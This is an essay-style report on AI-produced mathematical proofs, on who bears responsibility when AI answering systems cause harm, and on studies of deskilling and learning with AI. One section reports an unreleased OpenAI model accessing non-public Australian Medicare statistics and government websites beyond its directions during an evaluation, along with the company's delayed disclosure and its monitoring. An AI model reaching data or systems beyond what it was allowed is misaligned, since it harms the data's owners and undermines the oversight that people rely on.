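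More than half of the main results in the October release had no formal proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument of one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fourteen others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems on which its model failed.

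On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. This proof is still larger, at roughly 250,000 pages, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026). Someone who read 50 pages every day would take just under 14 years to finish it. Mathematicians are still assessing the claim, but some members of the Lean community have already expressed complete confidence in it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. If they are right, people will know that the hypothesis is true although nobody has read the proof. This differs from the case of Appel and Haken, who at least devised the plan that their computer carried out.

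### How mathematicians have responded

Some researchers are delighted. Michael Douglas of Harvard told reporters that the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Marcus du Sautoy says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

Others found the papers unreadable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject. It called for "a vision of science that centres human understanding", as The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports. Winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made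 a similar point in September in an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to Argumenty i Fakty's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ*, they see solving problems as a way to reach conceptual understanding, not an end in itself.

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, made his own work simpler. He is glad that someone has solved this case, but he doubts whether anyone understands the proof even now. Hardwig showed that scientists often use results they don't understand. But the physicists he described were relying, directly or through colleagues, on people who had the evidence and could explain it, while Kim may be relying on a manuscript that no one can explain.

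Many of the complaints are about bad writing, which OpenAI could fix. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the company plans to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI results, and its advisory group of mathematicians called the release the start of a process because people need time to understand the work and connect it to the rest of mathematics. Several mathematicians expect understanding and connecting such results to become the main part of their job. The mathematician who wrote CNA's commentary calls it digesting. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, opposes using such models on other grounds but, drawing on Thurston's essay, proposes that a mathematician should be someone who tries to understand how people understand mathematics. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts'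 *AI and Mathematics* (2026), would protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but wouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

### Whether an explanation on demand is enough

One could conclude from these cases that it is enough for a machine to have the understanding, as long as it can explain itself to anyone who asks. Most mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups have never studied its proof. They rely on a few experts they could in principle consult, but those experts tire and eventually die. A system that could explain any step at any hour, to a thousand people at once, would seem to be an improvement. Kim could ask it about the part he needed and ignore the rest, as he would with a colleague.

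The opposite conclusion is that humanity hasn't yet understood a truth that no person grasps, however well a machine could explain it, just as buying a textbook doesn't teach anyone chemistry. The example of the hundred readers also shows why asking for explanations as they become necessary may not be enough. Their visitor had to think to ask whether the main idea would solve a neighbouring problem, and people usually think of such questions because they already understand a good deal. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who was Kim's supervisor, considers the claimed Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. People built those structures to understand things, and it is not clear who would build the next ones if people stopped trying to understand.

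Both sides can be satisfied once someone has asked for an explanation and followed it, because a person then understands. They disagree about the time before that. The first conclusion would gain support if a system could explain a long proof it had found. Mathematicians could ask it where the proof uses each assumption, what fails without that assumption, and whether the method works for a related problem. Lean could check many of the answers. Correct answers that fitted together better than the Manhattan directions did would be good evidence that the system had a model of the proof. The evidence would be stronger if people who consulted the system only when necessary went on to prove new theorems and ask new questions as often as people who had studied the proof.

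The second conclusion would gain support if the system's explanations contradicted one another even though its formal proofs passed every check. It would also gain support if mathematicians left a field after a machine solved its problems, as they once left foliations, or if people who worked through a long proof kept finding ideas in it that the system's explanations had missed.

So far, the unreadable manuscripts only weakly support the second conclusion. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the model produced most of them from a single prompt that told it to solve the problem. They are therefore a poor test of how well it could explain a proof to someone who kept asking questions.

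No experiment would settle the whole disagreement, because some people value understanding for itself. A mathematician who wants to see why a theorem is true won't be content to hear that a machine understands it, even if her field is thriving. The pharmacist's patient mostly wants the medicine to be safe. The first conclusion is therefore easier to accept in medicine than in mathematics, as long as somebody can still tell when the machine's explanations are wrong.

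## Who is responsible when people and machines share the work

Suppose the answering system wrongly tells the pharmacist that a medicine is safe, and the patient spends three weeks in hospital. His family will want an explanation, but they will also ask who let this happen, who will pay for his lost wages, and who will stop it from happening to somebody else. These questions can have different answers, and people often misunderstand one another because they use the word "responsible" for all of them.

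### Four kinds of responsibility

Many people can cause the same harm. The developer's system produced the reply, the pharmacy chain told its staff to use the system, the doctor prescribed the second drug, and the pharmacist handed it over. If any one of these had not happened, the patient would have stayed well, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the harm each one caused. The patient also caused it by bringing in the prescription, but nobody would blame him for that.

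Blame depends on what each person did wrong, given what she knew and could have done, so there is no fixed amount to be divided among them. If the pharmacist skipped a check and a manager at the chain had hidden an earlier report of the same error, each may deserve as much blame as if the other had done nothing wrong. If everyone took proper care, there may be no blame.

Legal liability is mostly about money, so it does have a total. If the patient lost €100,000, a court can divide that sum among several parties, and they can insure against their shares. The law can also hold someone liable who did nothing wrong. In many countries a chain has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work, even if its managers chose and trained them well.

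The duty to prevent or repair harm falls largely on those who can. The developer can correct the system, the chain can warn its other shops, and the pharmacist can call her other patients who take the same two drugs. A rival company may have a duty to test its own system on this pair of drugs, although it played no part in the accident. People can divide this work, but if one of them fails to do their part, the others may have to do it.

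Philosophers agree that a machine can be responsible for harm in the sense of causing it, but they disagree about whether it can be responsible in other ways. They also disagree about whether using a machine can create a "responsibility gap", a case where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person meets the conditions for it.

### Matthias's argument from control and knowledge

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel. He assumes that someone is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives in light of them. The maker of an ordinary machine passes this control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns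 his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

Matthias thinks machines that learn break this arrangement. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole, though its operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the vehicle gathered the misleading experience by itself. In another example, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office building by trial and error, and any system that learns this way has to make some errors. The lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually keep waiting times as short as possible, but it couldn't have predicted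 this wait.

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could know what it would do and could control it.
2. When a machine learns from its surroundings, neither its maker nor its operator can know or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.

Matthias leaves aside whether the machine could be responsible, but if it can't be, nobody is. He doesn't think society can solve the problem by giving up such machines, because simpler ones couldn't handle tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis.

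Answering systems don't fit the second step perfectly. The lift keeps learning while it works, but a language model usually stays the same between updates, so the developer can test the same model that pharmacists will use. However, Matthias also points out that nobody can read what a neural network has stored. People have to infer it by trying examples, and no developer can try every question. The developer may therefore not have known that its system would get this pair of drugs wrong.

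The first step is easier to attack, because someone can control a risk without being able to predict the result. Another of Matthias's examples is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very rare by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm if people knew the system's limits beforehand. But a healthy man who receives one can still ask the designers to defend their choice, and he can blame them if they chose badly. They couldn't foresee his result, but they knew that some healthy people would get false alarms.

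Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he treats that as a separate matter and denies that statistics can fill the gap, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well doesn't rule out an error by any particular lift. He is right about that, but people don't need a guarantee to hold someone responsible for a risk. A developer that released its system for use in pharmacies after barely testing it on questions about drugs would be to blame for the patient's illness, even though it couldn't have predicted the word that caused it.

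The argument therefore applies best to harms that occur after everyone has taken a reasonable risk with reasonable care, which could be called accidents. Matthias himself says that if a technician on Earth loses an ordinary vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. The wrong "yes" feels different from a sandstorm, probably because it looks like something a person did, and the family could resent a colleague who gave the same answer.

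### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also be unclear when no machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results.

Suppose users complained that the answering system was long-winded, so an engineer shortened its replies, and a warning about liver enzymes disappeared. The pharmacy chain's purchasing manager bought the system based on tests done before this change. A regional manager heard that it was very accurate and reduced the time allowed for each prescription. The pharmacist, who had four minutes per patient, read the system's "yes" and handed over the drugs. Each of them acted fairly reasonably, given what they expected the others to do. Each may have been a little careless, but the blame for four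 small faults can seem too little when the patient spent three weeks in hospital.

People in this example knew enough between them to prevent the harm, but nobody combined what they knew, whereas in Matthias's examples nobody could have known enough. The remedy is routine communication. The developer has to tell its customers whenever it changes the model, and somebody at the chain has to read the notice.

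The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had faults, its designers had removed mechanical safety locks that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. After such an accident, people expect an account of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it is harder to say who was responsible when the system is more complex.

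### Replies to the gap

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. Even if nobody meets Matthias's conditions for control, people can ask the developer for its reasons, correct or withdraw the system, and change their own habits. This describes well what people do after accidents, but it is a less satisfying reply to the family, who may accept that everyone has responded sensibly and still feel that somebody has wronged them.

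Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are four kinds of responsibility gap, and that learning machines are not their only cause. Matthias described the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to those affected, as when the pharmacist can only tell the patient what was on her screen. A public accountability gap affects officials, as when a national health service makes its pharmacies use the system and the minister might be unable to tell parliament why the system approved certain combinations. In an active responsibility gap, engineers and managers don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't carry it out.

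This division is useful because closing one gap can leave the others open. The developer might compensate the family generously on condition that nobody discusses the case, which would leave the family without an explanation. Or it might explain everything in a public report without changing the system.

A third reply is that someone can volunteer to take responsibility. In a paper on military robots, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) argued that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what a robot does, even with no other link to its actions. The chain's chief pharmacist could promise to take responsibility for every answer the system gives in the shops. The family would then know whom to ask, and she would have a strong reason to test the system first.

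The pharmacist can take on the duties to explain and repair, and the chain can agree to pay. Blame is harder to volunteer for. A mother can apologise for a window her son broke and pay for the glass, but that doesn't make her the one who broke it. The pharmacist's promise also means little if she has no power to withdraw the system, or if she couldn't have refused to make the promise, as when a junior pharmacist "accepts full responsibility" by ticking a box in her contract.

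### The person nearest the machine

Matthias pointed out that an expert can't check every diagnosis if the system exists because no expert is available. But the pharmacist is an expert and was at the counter, so a pharmacy chain could easily conclude that her presence closes the responsibility gap.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can absorb blame and so protect a technological system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off, leaving the pilots about four and a half minutes to work out what was happening. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice in flying by hand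 at that height because the autopilot normally did it.

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking didn't work while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but her job was to watch a machine that almost never needed intervention, which people are notoriously bad at.

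If the pharmacist handles 200 prescriptions a day and needs five minutes to check each reply properly, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. A pharmacy chain that requires these checks but schedules her for eight hours has arranged for her to take the blame. It can fairly expect more of her if it gives her enough time, reliable reference books and permission to delay a prescription.

### Four ways of distributing responsibility

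The simplest scheme leaves all responsibility with the user. The patient then knows exactly whom to approach, and the user has a strong reason to be careful. The scheme also suits the companies that make answering systems, since they only have to advise people to check the replies.

*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* defends part of this scheme for researchers who use AI enhancements, such as future brain implants. It holds that a researcher remains as responsible as before for her mistakes but may sometimes share that responsibility with the group behind the enhancement, including the people who marketed and sold it. The paper opposes Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel's view that worrying about authorship obscures the ethical and social issues that AI output raises.

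A person can share responsibility and still have as much as before, because blame doesn't have to be divided like a bill. If a writer relies on an implant for answers and her article contains an invented experiment, readers can hold her fully to account for publishing it and also condemn the company that advertised the implant as infallible.

There is a good reason to be strict with researchers. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports a widely held view that scientists who depend on one another must be able to trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. An author who could pass responsibility for her mistakes to her software would leave her readers with nobody to trust. A researcher can also usually delay publication until she has checked her work. The pharmacist has a patient waiting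 and an employer who chose the system, so applying the same rule to her unchanged would be unfair.

A second scheme divides responsibility according to each party's fault or its control over what happened. Most people would probably find this the fairest. It requires someone to find out what everyone did, which may take years when a developer, an installer and a pharmacy chain all keep their records to themselves. If many parties were involved, each one's share might also be very small.

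Luciano Floridi proposes a third scheme in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), for harms that result from many actions, each of which may be harmless by itself. By default, he would assign full responsibility to every agent who helped cause the harm, whatever they intended. One of his models is strict liability, under which the law makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. Another is the way a neural network learns, by passing information about an error back through all the connections that led to it. If the agents know they will all be held responsible, each has a reason to watch for problems.

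This would be a very unfair way to assign blame, because the engineer who shortened the replies would bear as much blame as a manager who had hidden reports of poisonings. It makes much more sense as a way to assign the duty to prevent and repair harm, because it stops the engineer from thinking that safety is another department's job.

A fourth scheme holds the organisation responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a significant choice, can judge the options, and has the control to act on its judgement. A pharmacy chain that decides whether to buy an answering system seems to meet these conditions. This scheme can assign responsibility for faults that cannot be traced to any one person. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193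 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case failed because the law then required proof that a senior individual was guilty of the crime.

When we blame an organisation, the people in it may use that to avoid blame themselves. A fine on the organisation doesn't hurt a manager who hid a report and has since moved to another firm. So blaming the organisation works better if it doesn't excuse the people responsible, and List and Pettit don't think it should.

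It also raises the question of what an organisation knows. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, distinguishes two legal approaches. Under one, a company knows what its leading figures know. Under the other, a court may add together what many employees know separately. Perrier proposes to measure a company's knowledge of a fact by how quickly and reliably it could establish it. A search that takes time *T* and has error rate *ε* scores

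(1 − *ε*) ÷ (1 + *T*/*τ*),

where *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score is that of its best available search, and it counts as knowing the fact if the score reaches a threshold, which depends on the stakes.

Suppose the chain's files contain three old reports about this pair of drugs, and the reference time is one hour. An archivist who needs 40 hours to find them and is right 98% of the time scores 0.02. An AI search that takes one minute and is right 90% of the time scores 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8, the chain would know about the danger from the day it bought the search tool, even if nobody used it.

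Calling that knowledge is strange, like saying that someone with an answering system already believes its answers about Norwegian tax law. The score doesn't measure whether anyone had a reason to search for this pair rather than thousands of others. But courts also ask what a company ought to have known, and the measure is quite sensible for that purpose. Once a nurse has complained about the two drugs, a chain that won't do a one-minute search has a very poor excuse for not knowing.

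| Scheme | What the patient can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user bears everything | Go straight to the pharmacist | She may have had little control and may be unable to pay |
| Each party bears a share | Pursue each party for its part | The shares may be hard to establish or collect |
| Every contributor bears the whole | Go to any contributor | Someone who did very little may face the full burden |
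| The organisation bears it | Go to the chain or the developer | The people who made the mistakes may escape |

### What the patient recovers

The choice between separate shares and full responsibility can greatly affect what a victim receives. Suppose the patient's loss is 100, and a court finds four parties equally liable: the developer, the chain, the pharmacist and a small firm that installed the system. The installer is bankrupt and can't pay anything.

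If each party owes only its own share, the patient recovers 25 from each of the other three, or 75 in total. Under joint liability, he may claim the full 100 from any party that can pay. If he claims it from the developer, the developer can usually demand 25 each from the chain and the pharmacist, which leaves it 50 out of pocket. Some legal systems would also divide the installer's missing share among the three, so that each pays 33.33.

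Joint liability moves the risk that one party at fault goes bankrupt from the patient to the other parties at fault, without increasing the total damages. This seems right where those parties chose the installer and the patient had no say. It seems harsher on the pharmacist, who didn't choose the installer either, and whom the patient might sue for the full amount because she has good insurance. Many American states compromise by imposing joint liability only on parties whose share of the fault is above a certain level.

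### Whether the machine could bear a share

A machine would need some control over what it does to deserve blame. An answering system has a little, since its reply depends partly on its own processing. But John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, from whom Matthias takes his idea of control, think an agent's behaviour must also come from a process that belongs to the agent and responds to reasons.

Current systems respond to some reasons. If the pharmacist adds that the patient has liver disease, a good system may change its "yes" to "no". To be fully responsible, a system would probably also have to respond to moral reasons, for instance by being more careful because a mistake would hurt somebody. This is hard to test because a system that had merely learned that cautious replies usually follow the word "frail" might behave the same way. The system would presumably also need something to lose,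 which was the hardest condition for it to meet in order to give its word.

A company can be legally liable without feeling remorse, because the law treats it as a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. List has since tentatively defended limited legal personhood for AI systems that meet certain conditions, because he thinks that they, like organisations, are non-human agents. An AI system with legal personhood could hold a fund to compensate its victims. The fund would remain available if the developer went bankrupt, and victims wouldn't have to prove which human was at fault.

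More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea, and the Commission didn't adopt it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use such artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would struggle to hold them to account.

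Making the system a fifth liable party with no money of its own would shield the others by reducing each party's share to 20. Under separate shares, neither the installer nor the system could pay, so the patient would recover 60 instead of 75. If somebody put 20 into a fund for the system, he would recover 80. Under joint liability he would still recover 100, so the system's share would make no difference to him. He benefits from the money in the fund, and a legislature could secure that money by requiring the developer to buy insurance, without making its product a person.

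Another reason some people favour personhood is that AI systems may turn out to have interests that deserve protection. That would be an argument for giving them rights, but it wouldn't show that they should be held responsible for the developer's mistakes.

### What the law does now

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it also linked to a page where the airline stated that it gave no such discount after the journey. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused. The case went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

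Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave false information, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on it. In his view, customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

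He made two $10 errors in his arithmetic, both in the airline's favour, so the award should have been $670.88. Anyone can find the errors because he set out his calculation and signed the decision. They would have been hidden if a machine had given only the final amount.

Business Law Today points out that this wasn't a court decision, and it dealt with a simple case in which a company's chatbot misinformed a customer about the company's own prices. The patient could use similar reasoning if the chain's own chatbot had told him to take both drugs. The pharmacist would find it harder to use that reasoning against the developer of a general answering system. She is a professional, and the screen probably warned her to check, so a court might not find her reliance reasonable.

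A California law, AB 316, bars the defence that Rivers thought he had heard. Since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. So a developer can no longer rely on Matthias's conclusion, but it can still use one of his premises. The patient also has to establish grounds for holding the developer liable.

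The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that anybody was careless. A court may presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove it. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or learning they control. Where several businesses are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint, so the injured person can still claim full compensation from the others if one is bankrupt. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

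It is less certain that a wrong answer is a defect. The directive's introduction excludes mere information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain. The correct time was two to five minutes, and one reader suffered a severe skin reaction. The court decided, under the older rules, that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The developer of an answering system might compare its "yes" to the horseradish column, and the patient would compare it to a faulty thermometer. The thermometer seems closer because the system produced the reply itself, but a court will probably have to decide.

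To prevent harm, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, notice their own tendency to rely on it too much, reject its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

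These duties address part of Elish's complaint, though the Act gives no figure for how many prescriptions one pharmacist can sensibly oversee in a day. The duties depend on what a system is for. A general answering system isn't high-risk just because a pharmacist asks it about drugs. But a chain that made such a system its official prescription checker might take on the provider's duties as well as the user's.

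### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company said the model had accessed no personal health records.

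Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions about this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon began by saying OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". That is close to saying that the machine acted by itself, but Kwon did not use it as an excuse. He said it should not have happened and apologized on the company's behalf.

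The committee also asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers at once. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon replied that people at the company had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts, which he admitted was "not good enough". There is no responsibility gap in this part of the case, because people at OpenAI decided how to respond in August and September, even if nobody there could have predicted what the model would do in June.

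Kwon accepted a duty to prevent further breaches. He told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. He said it was also reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. But these were a company's promises about its own conduct, and OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

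Nobody at the hearing could impose a penalty. Several Australian experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. In November, reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, and he didn't answer directly. The government announced plans for mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. It expects to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

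Australia is also considering a new criminal offence of failure to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would be guilty if it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company had intended or predicted what the model did. This seems a fair answer to Matthias, because a developer that can't foresee a particular act can still take precautions against acts of that kind. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", and OpenAI could hardly make that argument about its own agents after June.

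## What experiments show about skill, learning and deference

Laws that require human oversight assume that the overseers can still judge what a machine produces. Experiments can test this, but four measurements are easy to confuse: how many prescriptions a pharmacist gets right with an answering system, how many she gets right without it, how many of the system's errors she notices, and how well she thinks she understands drug interactions. The system might improve her results while it is running, leave her worse off when it is down, and make her feel more knowledgeable throughout.

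### Experienced doctors with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Twenty randomised trials measured how doctors perform with this software, which raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced detection software made by Olympus in late 2021, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found an adenoma, a growth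 that doctors remove, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with the software off.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, but the evidence has some weaknesses. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have contributed. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain that. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly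 changed.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. They had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and people with that much practice are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen, and searched less carefully when it wasn't there. If so, they might start searching carefully again within days, without the retraining that a lost skill would require.

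The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a more reassuring Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The doctors got no worse at finding adenomas without the software. Those who had already been finding them in at least 25% of examinations got better, while the others neither improved nor declined. But the study covered only one centre, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. A small loss of skill is also easy to miss. If the true detection rate fell from 28.4% to 26.4%, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 7,800 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

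The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Doctors might search less carefully in the first few months and later learn from what the software shows them. Neither study assigned the software to doctors at random, so neither shows for certain how it affected them.

### Learning something for the first time

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). One group practised mathematics with their usual materials. A second also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would solve the problems for them, and a third had a tutoring version that gave hints instead. The ordinary chatbot improved students' marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor improved them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored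 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

The tutor prevented the harm, but the huge improvement in practice marks didn't carry over to the exam. A school that judged the two systems by students' homework would have thought both were a great success. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 review by the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues, attributes the poor exam results to the practice the students missed, since people acquire skills by practising them.

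Adults who already have related skills can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind. Its exact size is a little uncertain because Shen and Tamkin also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15% than 17%.

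The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone who had it finished the second task and four of the 26 programmers without it didn't. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with it, and Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors taught them a lot.

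Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants who had the assistant and sorted most of these participants into six groups by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
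| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, slightly above the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so thinking about the code seems to have been the effort that helped.

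These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious about how a library works might both ask better questions and score better on a quiz, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would have helped the people who delegated everything. Bastani's experiment is better evidence for that because it randomly assigned which students got the tutor.

The Next Web uses the study to illustrate "never-skilling", in which a beginner never gains a skill. Both The Next Web and Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, describe the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were beginners only with Trio, which they used for about an hour. They were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn the library. The study shows how people can finish a task without learning from it,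 but it doesn't show what happens to young programmers over their first five years in a job.

Cash and colleagues cite more encouraging, though preliminary, evidence that people can improve by asking AI for feedback or imitating its work, and that they keep some of the benefit when they no longer have access to it. A student who compares her draft with a better one still has to work out what makes it better.

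### Following a wrong answer

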